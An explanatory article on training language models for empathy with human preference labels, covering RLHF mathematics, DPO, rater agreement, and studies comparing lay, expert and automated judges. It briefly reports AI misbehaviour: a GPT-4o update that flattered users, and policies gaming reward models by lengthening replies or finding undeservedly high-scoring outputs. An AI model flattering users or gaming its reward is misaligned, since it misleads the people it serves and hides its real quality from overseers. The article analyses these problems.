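# Training language models with human preference labels for subjective qualities such as empathy

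## How a judgement of empathy becomes a training signal

Preference training adjusts a language model using people's comparisons of its replies. Developers use it for qualities that cannot be checked against a correct answer, such as warmth, tone and empathy. Human raters read two replies to the same message and record which is better. Each recorded choice is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to give any reply a single score. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

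Suppose a user types: "They let me go this morning after eleven years. I keep replaying the meeting, and I haven't told my family yet." Reply A reads: "I'm so sorry. Eleven years, and then one meeting. No wonder you keep going back over it. You did nothing wrong. What part of it stays with you most?" Reply B reads: "I'm sorry, that's hard news, though it happens to a lot of people. Before you sign anything, check your severance terms and ask how long your health cover lasts." Most readers will find A warmer, but B gives unrequested advice that may be worth a lot of money.

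### Why no program can mark these replies

If the user had asked for 17 × 23, one line of code could mark the answer by comparing it with 391 and giving a point for a match. A training score computed by a fixed check like this is called a verifiable reward. Nathan Lambert and colleagues introduced training on such rewards under that name in *Tulu 3* (2024). Their method replaces the reward model with an answer-matcher or a constraint-checker and keeps the rest of RLHF. The check takes almost no compute and returns the same score every time. It is also hard to game, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, provided that passing the check amounts to doing the task. If a verifiable reward still favours bad answers, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat that as a specification error, which can be fixed by rewriting the check.

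A developer could write a program to check that a reply to the message about the lost job is under fifty words, mentions the eleven years and ends with a question. "Eleven years? What did you do to get fired?" would pass all three checks. But empathy depends on how the words would come across to this person on this morning, and nobody has a program to check that. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives "Which tone is kinder?" as an example of a question with no right answer, where developers rely on preferences instead.

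### What the raters are judging

Labellers judge the text. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, define empathic communication as acknowledging a person's emotions, experiences and outlook, and responding to them sensitively, so that the person feels understood. They exclude empathy as a trait, meaning how well an individual understands what someone else feels, because applying that idea to a language model leads to confusion about what the word means.

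In people too, self-reported empathy is a poor guide to how empathic their messages are. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 participants comforted a chatbot that played someone in trouble, for instance over a lost job or a death in the family. They also filled in two questionnaires about how empathic they were. Their answers explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how empathic a language model rated their messages. The participants also misjudged their own messages. 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the model found that 9% had done so effectively. These results depend on the model's scoring, but when 150 people compared pairs of the conversations, their choices produced a similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.75 against the model's scores.

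That study scored six behaviours. Encouraging the other person to say more, validating their emotion and paraphrasing to show understanding count in a supporter's favour. Giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and playing down the feeling count against them. Reply A does well on these criteria and reply B does badly, which is roughly what a casual reader would say.

The list does not settle how to judge "You did nothing wrong". The message shows the user's feelings, which a reply can acknowledge, but it does not show how the user behaved at work. Telling the user they did nothing wrong is therefore endorsement, meaning agreement that they were in the right. Matthew Groh, who co-wrote both studies, warns against this in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), where the example of over-validation begins "You did everything right".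 Reply A therefore has one good element and one doubtful one, as many warm replies do.

### Collecting labels

Early in training, the model usually learns to imitate replies that people wrote. This is of limited use for tone, because there is no single correct reply. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the main reason for switching to comparisons at this point is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. So the current model, called the base model, drafts two replies, and raters choose between them.

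Some interfaces let raters give a single reply a thumbs up or down, while others show two replies side by side, with or without a button for a tie. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint. Lambert notes that even then, the training used only the direction of the preference and discarded its strength.

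The label records only that A beat B, not whether the rater liked the closing question, the mention of the eleven years or the assurance of blamelessness. It is also relative, so a rater who dislikes both replies still marks one of them as the winner. The rater is usually not the person who lost a job that morning. Lambert notes that practitioners have not settled whether the person who writes a message should also label the replies to it. Having someone else label them may reduce the reward for flattery, but with a message like this one, it also takes the judgement away from the only person who knows whether the reply helped.

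### From votes to scores

Say that ten raters compare the two replies and seven choose A. To train on that result, developers need numbers attached to the replies themselves. The standard tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score r and assumes that

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Solving for the gap between the scores gives

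r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)] = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

An even split would give a gap of 0, and nine votes out of ten would give a gap of 2.2. Only the gap has meaning, because scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as scores of 100.85 and 100. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, states that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. A high score is therefore no evidence that a reply is good in itself, since the reply may only have been compared with worse ones.

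Ten votes pin the gap down loosely. A conventional 95% interval around 0.85 runs from about −0.5 to 2.2, so the true preference could even lean towards B. The reward model makes up for this by pooling many comparisons. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and attach one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. In practice this means minimising the average of

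−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The resulting model can score replies no rater has seen, and the next step requires many such scores. The model reduces everything that influenced the raters to one scale. The formula also assumes that all raters share that scale and differ only by chance, but raters often disagree, and the three who chose B may want something else from a reply.

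### From scores to behaviour

The model in training is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one problem with maximising the policy's average score under no other constraint. If 51% of raters prefer one reply to another, the best unconstrained policy gives the preferred reply every time. Another problem is that the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, so a policy that moves far from such text can learn to produce odd replies with undeservedly high scores.

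Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the base model. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, training looks for the policy that maximises

average r(y) − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base)

where y is a reply. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between the two models: the average, over replies that the policy writes, of ln[policy(y) / base(y)]. It is zero when the models are identical. The number β sets the optimisation strength. When β is large, distance is cheap and the policy can go far in pursuit of reward.

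This problem has an exact solution:

policy(y) = base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Each reply keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In a comparison of two replies Z cancels, and the job-loss example reduces to

odds of A against B after training = odds before training × (7/3)^β

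Now let A and B stand for two types of reply, with the same score for every reply of a type, and let the base model write each type half the time. At β = 1 the odds become 7 to 3, so the trained model writes A-type replies 70% of the time, which matches the raters' split. At β = 3 the odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and the share rises to 93%. Training settles there because that share maximizes the objective. With β = 3 and B's score set to zero, the objective is 0.57 at a 70% share, 0.64 at 93%, and 0.62 at 100%. Going from 93% to 100% adds less reward than it adds in penalty for moving further from the base model.

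The starting point matters as much as β does:

| Optimisation strength | Base model writes A 20% of the time | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 37% | 70% | 90% |
| β = 3 | 76% | 93% | 98% |
| β = 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the trained model matches the raters' 70% only if the base model started out evenly divided, and Xiao and colleagues observe that no real language model is. In their example, a 70–30 preference for apples over oranges becomes 90–10 in the trained model, much like the top right cell of the table. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's choice almost disappears, preference collapse. This can happen even if the reward model contains no error.

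Their remedy replaces the distance penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across replies, so that the exact solution reproduces the reward model's proportions. The plain version badly damaged the prose of one small model. A version that applies the bonus only to text already fairly probable under the base model reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41% in two small models. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach a similar diagnosis by studying variety in general. They show that when the distance penalty is weak, the training target tends to concentrate on one kind of answer, so even an algorithm that optimizes that target perfectly will lose variety.

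Whether 93% is a problem depends on why three raters dissented. If they were careless and A is better for nearly everyone, the trained model reflects users' preferences better than the vote did. If they represent users who would rather hear about severance terms, training has turned a majority preference into nearly uniform behaviour, and those users will rarely get the reply they want.

In practice, training only approximates the formula. Early systems commonly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them and the algorithm changes the policy in small steps. Developers can also leave the model unchanged, draw N replies, score them all and send the one with the highest score. If the model is equally likely to write A-type and B-type replies, and every A-type reply scores above every B-type reply, drawing four replies produces an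 A-type reply 94% of the time, because a B-type reply is sent only when all four are B-type. Both methods turn a modest majority in the preference votes into a large majority in the replies users receive.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy without a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy. If a policy is optimal for some reward, the reward of a reply equals (1/β) × ln[policy(y) / base(y)] plus a constant that is the same for every reply to that message. Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels and the scaled log-ratios can replace the scores in the formula. Training then raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against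 the base model, and takes larger steps on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. It doesn't require generating new replies during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based training on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. However, it still assumes one shared scale, and Liu and colleagues note that an explicit reward model can still be the better choice when data are scarce.

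The DPO paper defines β differently. There, β multiplies the distance penalty, so it is the reciprocal of the β above, and a small value means a strong push. A DPO setting of 0.1 corresponds to the bottom row of the table. Xiao and colleagues also use the DPO definition.

### Agreement and what it is worth

All this arithmetic takes the labels as given. A developer who wants to know whether to trust them can begin by asking whether raters agree more often than chance would have them agree. Suppose two raters each mark 100 replies as empathic or not, and agree on 80. That sounds respectable. But suppose too that each says "empathic" 80% of the time. Two people who handed out that verdict at random, at that rate, would both say yes on 64 replies and both say no on 4, and so agree on 68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters have filled:

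κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had said "empathic" half the time, the same 80 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.6. Correcting for chance matters for empathy because most replies from a modern chatbot sound at least somewhat kind, and raters who say yes to nearly everything will agree often while barely distinguishing between replies.

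Researchers use a weighted kappa for ratings on a scale. In the quadratic version, which Kumar and colleagues use in their study of judges, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea and equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

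Both statistics measure reliability, not validity, which is whether a label measures the quality it is named after. Raters who always picked the longer reply would agree perfectly, but their labels would not measure empathy. Similarly, all ten raters in the example might choose A because it says "You did nothing wrong", and the data would then record a preference for endorsement as a preference for empathy.

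Experts show a milder form of the problem. Kumar and colleagues asked three experts nine questions about each reply in a set, including whether it would make the other person feel understood, validated, affirmed or accepted. The experts agreed with each other more on these questions (mean weighted kappa 0.60) than on those from three other frameworks. But for eight of the nine questions, each expert's answers could largely be predicted from that expert's answers to the other questions. The experts shared a general impression of each reply, and the separate questions added little to it. A reward model trained on the answers about feeling "validated" would have learned that general impression.

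No later step in the pipeline corrects a label of this kind. Shapira and colleagues write that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one, and a systematic bias in a learned reward reflects the people who gave the feedback.

### History

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models to write summaries in 2020. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used it to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless.

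### Four views of whose judgement should count

The mathematics is the same whoever supplies the labels, so most of the argument about training for empathy is over who should judge it. Some argue that ordinary people's preferences should set the standard, because they are the ones who must feel understood. Others want experts in counselling, clinical work or communication to define empathy, because untrained readers miss much of what makes a reply effective. Supporters of automation argue that human labels can be replaced by simulated users (language models that play a person and report how that person feels) together with written rubrics that list what a good reply contains. Critics of all three approaches argue that raters' approval is the wrong target, because people can approve of replies that mislead them or leave them worse off.

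## The view that ordinary people's preferences should set the standard

The main argument for training on ordinary people's preferences is that only the person receiving a reply can report whether they feel understood, and Kumar and colleagues define empathic communication partly by that result. If the user who lost a job reads reply A and feels understood, an expert may still fault the wording but cannot overrule the feeling.

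*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes this view as a recipient-focused perspective. Whether the reader feels cared for, comforted and validated matters more, on this view, than the critics' objection that a model's empathy is fake because it feels nothing.

Preference labels are also easy to give. Lambert points out that judging a reply is easier than writing one. Defining empathy is even harder, and most people would wince at "At least you had eleven good years" without being able to name the rule it breaks. Asking people for their rules may even mislead. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a companion chatbot, gives the example of a user who claims to like enthusiastic, emotional replies but wants calm, practical guidance when under heavy stress. Asking people to choose between two actual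 replies partly avoids this gap between what they say they want and what helps them.

The person choosing between responses is rarely the recipient, so the argument justifies the usual practice only if someone like the recipient, with ordinary experience of bad news, would react in much the same way.

### How people rate model replies against human ones

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran the most careful test with lay raters, reported in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. They wrote ten short first-person accounts, half of good experiences and half of bad ones, and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. Across four experiments, 556 online participants read one GPT-4 reply and one human reply to each account (only six of the accounts in the fourth experiment), rated both for compassion on a five-point scale and picked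 the better one.

| Human writers | Participants | Compassion: GPT-4 / human | Chose GPT-4, source hidden | Chose GPT-4, source shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 5 of 10 online volunteers | 54 | 4.08 / 3.50 | majority | – |
| Same 5 | 197 | 4.06 / 3.60 | 68% | 57% |
| 5 crisis-line responders | 247 | 4.08 / 3.47 | 74% | 62% |
| Crisis-line responders | 58 | 3.91 / 3.41 | – | majority |

GPT-4's lead in compassion ratings shrank but did not disappear when participants knew a machine had written the reply. The lead was also larger for bad experiences than for good ones (0.85 points versus 0.32 in the first experiment). In the fourth experiment, participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. GPT-4 led on all three, and these ratings accounted for part of its lead in compassion. However, the validation items covered agreeing with the person as well as acknowledging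 their feelings, so the validation score mixes empathy with endorsement.

The human replies provide a limited basis for comparison. Ten people wrote all of them, and the crisis-line responders had trained for telephone calls, which depend heavily on tone of voice and timing. In a supplementary comparison, raters found the selected amateurs no less compassionate than the responders. The experiments show that GPT-4 wrote better-liked short notes to strangers than these ten people did, which is a narrower result than outperforming experts at support.

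Reviews of medical studies have found similar results. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies that compared replies from chatbots and health workers, and pooled 13 of them. The chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on empathy (95% interval 0.54 to 1.20), which means that in a random pairing the chatbot's reply would get the higher rating about 73% of the time. The gap was 1.03 for GPT-4 alone and 0.51 for GPT-3.5, though the interval for GPT-3.5 included zero. Dermatologists scored higher than the chatbots in both dermatology studies.

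The results behind that average varied widely, and chance accounts for almost none of the variation between studies. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question. Reply length may also explain part of the gap. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the clinicians' replies, but its brief ones did not differ significantly from them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap of 1.02, but it pooled only four studies. It also shares material with the earlier review, including a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in which health professionals judged 45.1% of chatbot replies empathic, against 4.6% of physicians' replies.

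These reviews support the lay-preference view less strongly than they appear to. Lay people, or patients standing in for the original patient, rated replies in only seven of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues found. The other raters were mostly clinicians, students and researchers, who may or may not agree with lay raters.

A larger limitation is that all these studies, including the lay experiments, compare a model with a person. Preference training requires raters to choose between two replies from the same model, and both may sound kind. A rater who reliably prefers GPT-4's reply to a hurried physician's may have no stable preference between two drafts by GPT-4. The studies show that people notice and like the warmth of model replies, but not how well they can judge small differences in it.

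### When the rater is the person in distress

All these raters were bystanders who had not lost the job themselves. Bystanders are a reasonable substitute for recipients if both favour the same replies, so several studies have asked recipients directly.

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had participants describe a complicated situation in their own lives, gave them a reply from either a person or an AI system, and asked how heard they felt. AI replies made them feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from AI lowered the rating. When replies were labelled truthfully, participants felt equally heard by both because the two effects cancelled out. Ovsyannikova's bystanders, by contrast, still favoured GPT-4 when they knew the source. The source of a comforting message may therefore matter more to the person who needs it than to a bystander, but the comparison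 is only suggestive because the two studies used different replies.

In the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined themselves in a situation, chose a human or an AI to respond, and rated the reply on a seven-point scale. AI replies scored 0.89 points higher than human replies among 152 online participants and about 0.8 points higher among 196 students. In the third study, with 195 students, the difference was only about 0.2 points. That study used the stronger human replies from Ovsyannikova's experiments, so the size of the AI's advantage depends heavily on who writes the human replies. Participants also rated only replies from sources they had chosen, and they chose humans more often than AI, so the AI ratings may come disproportionately from moments when people were open to a machine's reply.

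Their fourth study comes closest to meeting the requirements of the recipient argument. The researchers asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives for which they wanted empathy, and to choose a source for each. They then obtained replies to one or two of the situations, and 140 of the participants returned to rate the replies. A developer could use the same procedure with two model replies to collect a preference label from a true recipient. The harder part is finding enough people in real distress who are willing to label replies.

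People who take part in a conversation can also report effects that a bystander would not feel. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 participants. In four of them, people discussed actual slights or rude treatment with a human or an AI supporter. Those who talked to AI worried less about being judged, which improved their well-being. They also expected little empathy from AI, and when it exceeded that expectation, they rated its support as more effective.

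Relief at not being judged and surprise at a machine's warmth depend only partly on the words of the reply. A recipient's rating therefore reflects something that a bystander's does not, but part of it may be pleasant surprise, which could fade as people get used to warm machines. This problem should be smaller in preference training because both replies in a pair come from the same model, so both feelings should raise the two ratings by similar amounts. The evidence is also limited to minor upsets, and outcomes were measured immediately after the conversation.

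Recipients also differ from one another. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot that helps people reinterpret stressful events, one participant found its message "kind" despite knowing it was automated, while another complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old user said ChatGPT had responded to his father's death like a human who genuinely cared, which led him to open up more. A bystander who prefers the warmer of two replies would have served him well but irritated the participant who disliked the mimicry.

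Together, first-person studies suggest that bystanders can predict tolerably well how the average recipient would judge a reply when nobody knows who wrote it. The studies give much less reason to trust a bystander's prediction of how a particular person would judge it.

### Preferred replies that nobody preferred

Two systems show that training for empathy can depart far from recipients' judgements, or from anybody's. The earlier one, *EmPO* (Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues, 2024), applied direct preference optimisation to EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of about 25,000 conversations between people. Each conversation has a theme set by one of 32 emotion labels.

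Sotolar and colleagues used the human listener's original reply as the preferred one in each training pair. For the rejected one, they drew a random reply from conversations labeled with the opposite emotion on a chart by the psychologist Robert Plutchik. A sad message about a lost job might be paired with "That's wonderful, you must be so proud!" They drew a new rejected reply in each of three passes through the data.

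People contributed the conversations and the emotions behind them, but no rater compared the two replies in a pair. Such pairs can teach a model to match a user's mood. They help little in choosing between replies A and B in the job-loss example, because both fit the mood and differ in advice and reassurance.

People rated the replies only after training. Raters with an education in psychology or social work scored replies to 135 conversations, with three raters for each reply. They gave the untuned model, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot called Zephyr, the highest scores for empathy. They scored the original human replies, which training had treated as preferred, lower than those from every version of the model.

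Length accounts for some of this. Zephyr's replies averaged 152 characters and the trained model's 63, close to the human average of 65. On most dimensions, the trained model did as well as or better than a version of Zephyr limited to about 75 characters. It also improved on an automatic empathy measure, but that measure scores replies by how close they are to the original human replies, which the raters liked least.

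### Echo-N1 and the reference reply

Zhang and colleagues, at the start-up NatureSelect, accept that the user's needs should set the standard but doubt that an outside annotator can judge them. A reply that feels natural to an expressive user may feel intrusive to a reserved one, and they argue that annotators would end up judging replies by their own tastes. They instead have a language model infer what the user wants and a person check the result.

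For each conversation that a person has annotated, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro infers the user's situation, preferences and sensitivities, and writes five replies graded from 1 to 5. The original annotator then verifies this output. Gemini rewrites replies graded 3 or lower to produce a "golden" reply. It doesn't rewrite higher-graded replies, because rewriting often made them worse. Each preference pair consists of a golden reply and a lower-graded one.

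People therefore check a ranking that a machine has proposed. This takes less work than making a fresh choice, but a checker who has already seen the grade may be inclined to accept it. The check also comes before the rewriting that produces the golden reply.

The team used these pairs to train a judge model that compares two replies and reasons in writing before it decides. During reinforcement learning, the judge compares each new reply with a fixed reference reply to the same message:

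empathy reward = 1 if the judge prefers the new reply to the reference, and 0 otherwise

The references are Gemini replies graded 3, so the policy earns the reward by beating a middling answer. Comparing replies with these references also gives the reward a fixed meaning, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. A second reward favours replies that sound human. Its judge was trained on text already known to come from a person or a machine, so the training used people's writing but not their opinions about empathy.

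The team also trained a conventional reward model, WorldPM-72B, on the same empathy pairs. It picked the preferred reply in 98% of held-out pairs, against 93% for the pairwise judge. It was also more accurate on replies from an unfamiliar model, by 78% to 69%. But when the team used WorldPM's scores for training, the policy's replies grew until they reached the maximum length. The golden replies had usually been longer than the rejected ones, and WorldPM had learned to reward length itself. Having WorldPM compare each reply with a reference only delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Training with the pairwise judge did not cause this growth. High accuracy on held-out preferences was therefore a poor guide to which model would be safe to train against.

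The finished 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model in 80% of comparisons on the team's private empathy test. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the test, and it had also written the training replies and the references. The result shows that training moved the model towards the kind of reply Gemini rates as empathetic, but only users could say whether they felt better understood.

### Clicks and continued conversation

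Chat products already collect cheaper labels from their users. These include deliberate ratings, such as a thumbs-up, and implicit signals, such as thanking the model, writing a longer message or continuing to talk. In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on implicit signals from recorded conversations, including the sentiment of users' messages, laughter and conversation length. Developers can gather huge numbers of these signals without hiring raters, and the signals come from the person whose feelings are at stake.

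Continued conversation is an unclear signal of whether a reply helped. Suppose the user who lost a job receives reply A and keeps typing. The reply may have helped, or it may have missed the point and left the user explaining again. Reply A also ends with a question, which invites an answer whether or not the user feels understood. Another user might read reply B, then close the app to check the severance terms or tell the family. A system that counts continued conversation as success would record that as a failure.

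A thumbs-up is less ambiguous, but many users never click it, and those who do may differ from the rest. The user has usually seen only one reply, so the click doesn't show whether another would have been better. Training on these clicks can also reward a reply as much for agreeing with the user as for understanding them. This risk became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and had been trained partly on such clicks.

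## The view that trained experts should define empathy

Supporters of expert judgement argue that comforting someone is a skill with known components, and that in a crisis the most pleasing reply may be the wrong one.

### A skill that people can learn

Practice alone does not seem to teach empathy. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) analysed 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife, an online network where untrained people support one another, and found that most supporters did not become more empathic with time.

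Instruction can raise empathy scores quickly. In the experiment where 968 people comforted a chatbot, Kumar and colleagues showed some participants two videos lasting about a minute and a half in total, and gave others written feedback from an AI coach. The videos raised empathy scores by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98, and the two together by 1.26. The coach taught the same six behaviours that the scoring model looked for, so the gains are evidence that people can learn those behaviours, but not that they are the right ones for defining empathy.

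Lay people's judgments give the list some support. The 150 outside raters in that study picked the higher-scoring of two conversations 93% of the time when the scores were ten points apart on a scale from −12 to 12, 73% of the time at five points, and 51% at one point. (A fitted curve puts the first two figures lower, at 79% and 65%.) Untrained people therefore recognise what the experts mean by empathy when the difference is large. But two drafts from one model may differ by only one point, where the raters did no better than chance. A one-point gap may also be noise in the model's scoring rather than a real difference.

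Lay raters can also misread a reply. In their study of judges, Kumar and colleagues found that in 48% of the conversations experts had marked as dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. One supporter had written "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts called dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as everybody's. Four crowdworkers gave it four different labels, only one of which was "dismissing emotions". Reply B in the job-loss example has the same fault in the phrase "though it happens to a lot of people". Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 questions, perhaps because they gave supporters credit for meaning well.

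Non-expert users may struggle to tell levels of empathy apart but still benefit from more of it, according to *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of chatbots that coach people to exercise. The evidence is indirect, since it links a language model's empathy scores to users' own check-in forms. If the finding holds, these users' preference labels would not capture a difference in empathy that affects them.

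The argument is strongest when the user is in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a conversation with a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. A reply that agreed would probably make the user feel believed. In the reply OpenAI presents as good, the model acknowledges the fear, states that no outside force can steal or insert thoughts, offers calming exercises and suggests a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. The user is poorly placed to choose between these two replies, and another person without clinical training may not know which is safer.

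### Four written definitions

An expert definition usually takes the form of questions about a conversation. Kumar and colleagues compared four sets.

| Framework | Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 1–5 | Whether the responses show understanding of the speaker's feelings, stay on topic and are easy to understand |
| EPITOME | 0–2 | Whether the response expresses warmth or concern (emotional reactions), tries to explore the person's experiences and feelings (explorations), and communicates an understanding of them (interpretations) |
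| Perceived Empathy | 1–7 | How far the response would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; how much emotional support and practical advice it gives; how much effort went into it |
| Lend an Ear | 1–5 | How far the supporter validated emotions, encouraged elaboration and paraphrased to show understanding; how far they gave unsolicited advice, shifted the focus to themselves or dismissed emotions |

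Empathetic Dialogues comes with the dataset that Sotolar and colleagues used to train EmPO. Only one of its three questions concerns empathy, and the other two would also suit a chatbot that doesn't need empathy. Perceived Empathy comes from Yin, Jia and Wakslak's study of whether people feel heard. For most of its questions, the rater has to predict how the recipient will react, and it isn't obvious that a professor of communication will do that better than anyone else. Lend an Ear draws on counselling methods and research on doctors' conversations with patients, and most of its questions are about behaviour that a rater can point to in the text.

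The frameworks treat advice differently. Reply B's warning about severance terms would raise its score for practical advice under Perceived Empathy but count against it under Lend an Ear. Advice earns no marks under EPITOME, and Empathetic Dialogues has no question about it. A developer who hires experts must still choose which questions to give them, and that choice may determine whether the trained model mentions health cover to someone who has just lost a job.

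### Marking a reply with EPITOME

Sharma and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to adapt scales for face-to-face therapy to short written replies. Each of the three components gets 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is weak and 2 if it is strong. A rater might mark reply A like this:

| Component | Words in reply A | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "I'm so sorry." | 1 | It shows concern but does not spell out the feeling, as "I feel really sad for you" would |
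| Interpretations | "No wonder you keep going back over it." | 2 | It refers to this user's experience, whereas "I understand how you feel" would get 1 |
| Explorations | "What part of it stays with you most?" | 2 | It asks about the meeting that the user keeps replaying, whereas "What happened?" would get 1 |

A stricter rater could give the question a 1, because it names no feeling. Reply B would get 1 for its condolence, 1 or 2 for "that's hard news" and 0 for explorations. If a developer added up the marks, Reply A would get five out of six and Reply B would get two or three.

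"You did nothing wrong" does not change A's total. It resembles "Everything will be fine", which Sharma and colleagues give as an example of a weak emotional reaction, and A already has the mark for a weak reaction. EPITOME also deducts nothing for endorsement, so training a model on the total would not teach it to drop the sentence.

EPITOME is still in use. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to connect the scoring of replies to a distinction in psychology, matching emotional reactions to affective empathy (sharing a feeling) and interpretations to cognitive empathy (understanding it). Experts agree on explorations much more readily than on the other two components.

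### How OpenAI used clinicians

The largest documented industrial case is OpenAI's 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed over several months. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. According to OpenAI, each did one or more of the following: wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts, analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from different models, or gave general advice.

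The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, and had outside experts review its definitions. Each taxonomy describes the features of one kind of sensitive conversation and sets out desired and undesired behaviour. The update covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning signs that someone has become attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. In one sample conversation, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The model replies warmly but says it is there to add to what other people give the user, not to replace those people. Some users would prefer a simple thank-you.

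OpenAI used the taxonomies both to teach the model and to measure it. On the teaching, OpenAI reports only that it "post-trained" the model and gives no details of the method. The results come from three kinds of measurement:

| Area | Automated score on hard cases, August → October model | Clinicians' count of undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | Estimated rate of non-compliant replies in live traffic, compared with August |
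|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% → 97.6% | 42% lower (n = 507) | about 80% lower |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27.3% → 92.6% | 39% lower (n = 677) | 65% lower |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% lower (n = 630) | 65% lower |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines the automated scores for the first two rows. A language model checks each reply for anything that the company's policy on that subject disallows. The score, called "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that pass. So 97.6% means that the grader found no disallowed content in 97.6% of replies to difficult conversations about emotional dependence. A cold reply could pass, and the score does not measure whether anyone felt understood. The addendum labels the psychosis row "mental health", but the test covers only possible delusions, psychosis and mania, not ordinary sadness or stress.

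OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were low and almost any changed model would probably have scored higher. The company also warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic, where such conversations are rare. It estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

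The clinicians' ratings are a useful check because people made them, but they used the older GPT-4o as their baseline, so the middle column cannot be compared directly with the other two. That column also gives only relative changes, so a fall from 50 bad replies in 100 to 30 and a fall from 5 to 3 would both appear as 40%.

### What 71–77% agreement means

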